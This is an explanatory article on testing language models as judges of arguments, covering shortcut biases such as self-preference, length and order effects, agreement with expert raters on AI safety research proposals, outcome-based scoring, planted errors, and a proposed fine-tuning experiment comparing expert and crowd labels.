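Among the 13 models that Feng and colleagues compared, the more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. The rank correlations between consistency and accuracy on human-labelled benchmarks were 0.80 and 0.89. Consistency is therefore an easy way to compare existing models, but it may no longer indicate accuracy once a model has been trained directly for it. The model trained by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues became much more consistent on moral choices but slightly worse at interpreting fables.

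The judge should react only to changes in substance that matter to the argument. A good test therefore includes irrelevant factual edits, such as changing the name of the county in the roundabout argument, and checks that the rating stays the same. It also checks that better evidence raises the rating and worse evidence lowers it.

### Shortcuts that look like good judgement

Even a crossed test can mislead if the strong arguments differ from the weak ones in some other way, such as who wrote them. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, for example, models wrote most of the weak critiques. A judge may also favour its own writing, which Feng and colleagues list among the known biases of model judges. The remedy is to have every author write both strong and weak arguments.

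Length needs similar care, because good arguments often contain more reasons, which makes them longer. The two roundabout arguments avoid the problem, since "did not change" and "also fell by half" are almost the same length. When arguments can't be matched this way, a tester can include long ones with weak evidence and short ones with strong evidence.

A simple program can help find shortcuts nobody has thought of. The tester trains it to predict the labels from superficial features alone, such as word counts, punctuation and common phrases. If the program does nearly as well as the judge, the test can't show that the judge has learned anything more.

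If a topic is familiar, a model can rate the conclusion instead of the argument. A model that already knows that roundabouts reduce injuries may accept bad arguments for them as readily as good ones. The tester can check for this by asking for the model's opinion before showing it any argument, or avoid it by writing arguments about invented places and products. The test topics also have to be absent from the training data. If a developer splits a dataset at random, arguments about the same question will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can do well by remembering which side the raters favoured.

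Order effects are easier to handle. If the tester shows each pair of arguments in both orders and averages the results, a judge can't gain by favouring whichever argument comes first. Averaging doesn't improve the judge itself, and one that always chose the first argument would score 50%, the same as guessing. The tester should also give forceful wording to the better and the worse side equally often, as in the experiment with detective stories.

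A shortcut is hardest to see when one model supplies the labels and a similar model is the judge. Suppose the labelling model gets 20 of 100 arguments wrong, mostly by approving fluent nonsense. The judge repeats 18 of these mistakes and makes four of its own. It agrees with 94% of the labels, but only 78% of its verdicts are right. Testing the judge against more labels from the same model would never reveal this gap.

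Cai and colleagues' results may contain an example. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the candidate answers and was also one of the 14 judges. Even without explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any judge, although it was about average at answering the questions itself. This is probably because it was checking its own mistakes. Human labels for part of the test set, or at least labels from an unrelated model, would give some protection against this.

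### Agreement with experts

All of this assumes that someone knows which arguments are strong. When nobody does, the usual substitute is to compare the judge with experts.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* with AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, in response to 45 questions, so authorship could not reveal which were better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

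Before the discussion, two researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points, and they let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. Without that limit, one proposal would have been in 40 of 166 pairs, giving a judge's opinion of it far too much influence.

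This left 92 pairs. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original rater agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels. The estimate is somewhat artificial, because different researchers often scored the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. It was the only one to score clearly above chance, though even that is uncertain. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which is some evidence that its result was not just luck.

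Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues describe both as among the leading models on general tests of how well models carry out tasks. A model can therefore be good at carrying out tasks without being good at judging research proposals.

The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because the researchers had an hour to discuss each group of five questions, while the models had no discussion. Filtering also raised the human figure by removing the pairs the researchers were least sure about. It is fair to say that models agree with researchers less than researchers agree with one another after discussion and with the doubtful pairs removed.

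The models may also have rewarded proposals for how well they answered the question that prompted them, although the instructions told raters and models not to focus on this. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions correctly. If its overall score comes from the same set-up, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

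Giving models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences had mixed results. The models' written justifications show that they often used the examples to infer which techniques particular researchers liked. A judge can come to agree with experts more often this way without learning anything about the merits.

Disagreement between experts also limits what a high score can mean. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If each were right about 87% of the time, they would agree 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then match only 87% of either expert's labels, and a judge that matched 95% would be repeating some of that expert's errors. Real experts share training and opinions, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and they could agree 77% of the time while being right less than 87% of the time.

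Some disagreements may have no right answer. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal. They attributed another 23% to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Rereading can fix the misreadings. An experiment might settle the disputes about expectations, but not those about which qualities matter most.

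### Disputes that data later settled

Testers can use questions that were open when people argued about them and have since been answered. They give the model the arguments made at the time, then compare its verdict with the answer. The answer has to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model may repeat it from memory.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how well a model judges, because a good argument can have a false conclusion. Over many disputes, a tester can score the judge's probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose the arguments justify 70% confidence in each of 100 claims, and 70 turn out to be true. A judge that gives 70% every time scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One that gives 95%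 every time favors the correct answer equally often but scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% every time.

The score is more informative if the judge states a probability both before and after reading the arguments. A judge that knows the subject well may start with a good score, so only the improvement shows how much the arguments helped. The tester can then reword the losing side's case more forcefully, repeat the test, and see how much of the improvement disappears.

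Two recent benchmarks use outcomes to measure research taste, though neither tests how well a model judges arguments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the results determine the score. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, and its choices of experiment were worth a 2.3-fold increase in computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the poor scores on *TASTE*, because those come from different models. Experimental results also correct a model when it is wrong, while a judge reading a proposal gets no such feedback.

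*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Later publications are plentiful and cost nothing to label. But they show what researchers chose to work on, which depends on fashion and funding as well as on whether an idea was right.

Disputes that data have settled also tend to be narrow and measurable, so a judge could do well on them and still weigh arguments about ethics or policy poorly.

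### Planted errors

A tester who puts an error into a sound argument knows where it is and doesn't need to wait for data. In the weak roundabout argument, for example, the planted error is crediting the roundabouts with a fall that happened everywhere.

The judge should see the original argument as well as the version with the planted error, or it could pass by rejecting everything. It should also see a version with a harmless edit of about the same size, because a model may notice that a text has been altered without understanding what is wrong with it. Asking the judge to name the error tests whether it rejected the argument because of that error. For example, it might reject an argument about roundabouts because the sample was small, when the planted error was a missing comparison.

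Cai and colleagues tested whether explanations mislead judges only about things the judges don't know. They took 70 questions that nearly every model in a group could answer and paired each with a deliberately wrong answer. Persuasive explanations still led judges to accept some of these answers, including on questions they had answered correctly by themselves, where the mistake could not be due to a lack of knowledge.

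Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. A person who makes a mistake in good faith usually builds the rest of the argument to fit it, while an inserted mistake may clash with the sentences around it. A judge that misses planted errors is unlikely to catch natural ones, but finding them all doesn't prove much about how it handles real arguments. It makes sense to combine this test with expert ratings and settled disputes, which have different weaknesses.

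### The missing experiment

These tests could show whether a judge learns more from debates decided by evidence than from the same debates decided by persuasiveness. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

The experiment would start with a few hundred debates on varied topics. Experts would check the facts that both sides cited, then label each debate by which side had the better evidence and reasoning. Ordinary readers would label the same debates by which side they found more convincing. The developer would then fine-tune two copies of one model, one on each set of labels, using the same debates in the same order and the same settings.

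The readers' votes and the experts' ratings should be about equally reliable. If the votes were much noisier, the judge trained on them might do worse because of the noise and not because of the standard. The developer could collect more votes per debate until two separate groups of readers agreed with each other about as often as two groups of experts did.

The test also depends on how often the two kinds of label disagree. If they disagree on 200 of 1,000 debates, both judges would train on the same labels for the other 800, and any difference between them might be too small to detect. But training only on those 200 would create a new shortcut. The more persuasive side has the worse evidence in every one of them, so a judge could match the experts by always choosing the less persuasive side.

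Adding 200 debates on which the labels agree would remove the shortcut, because the more persuasive side would then have the better evidence exactly half the time. This balanced set would test whether a model can learn from labels to separate evidence from persuasiveness. The original mixture would test whether expert labels are worth their cost when ordinary votes usually pick the same winner, which is a more practical question.

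Expert labeling would take a manageable amount of time. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. If each side of a debate took as long, four experts could label 400 debates in about 530 combined hours. The conceptual reasoning judge improved a great deal with 262 training examples, so 400 could be enough to show an effect.

The results would be easier to interpret if the developer tested two more copies of the model. One would get no training, and the other would train on the same debates with random labels, to show how much of any change comes from practice with the format. The developer should also repeat each kind of training several times, since runs with identical labels can differ by chance. Every copy would then take the crossed test on topics absent from the training debates, with some arguments that contain planted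 errors and some that experts had rated.

| Result on new topics | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The judge trained on evidence discriminates better and wording affects it less | The labels taught a standard that carries over, and careful labelling is worth paying for |
| Wording affects it less, but it discriminates no better | It learned to discount forceful language, not to find flaws |
| It is better only on topics from the training debates | It learned facts about those topics, or the experts' opinions on them |
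| Both trained judges improve by the same amount | Readers' votes carry enough information about the evidence, or training brought out an ability the model already had |
| The judge trained on persuasiveness is better | The votes were more reliable, or the experts applied too narrow a standard |
| Neither is better than the untrained model | The labels were too few or too noisy, or the model had nothing left to learn from them |

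If both judges improved equally, the copy trained on random labels would help explain why. If that copy improved as much as they did, the labels contributed nothing. If it stayed at the untrained model's level, the votes and the expert ratings must have taught something in common, and a developer could rely on votes except for debates in which the better speaker had the worse evidence. The test would also have to be large for a tie to be convincing. With 100 arguments in each cell, the experiment would probably miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation in how well the judges tell strong arguments from weak ones.
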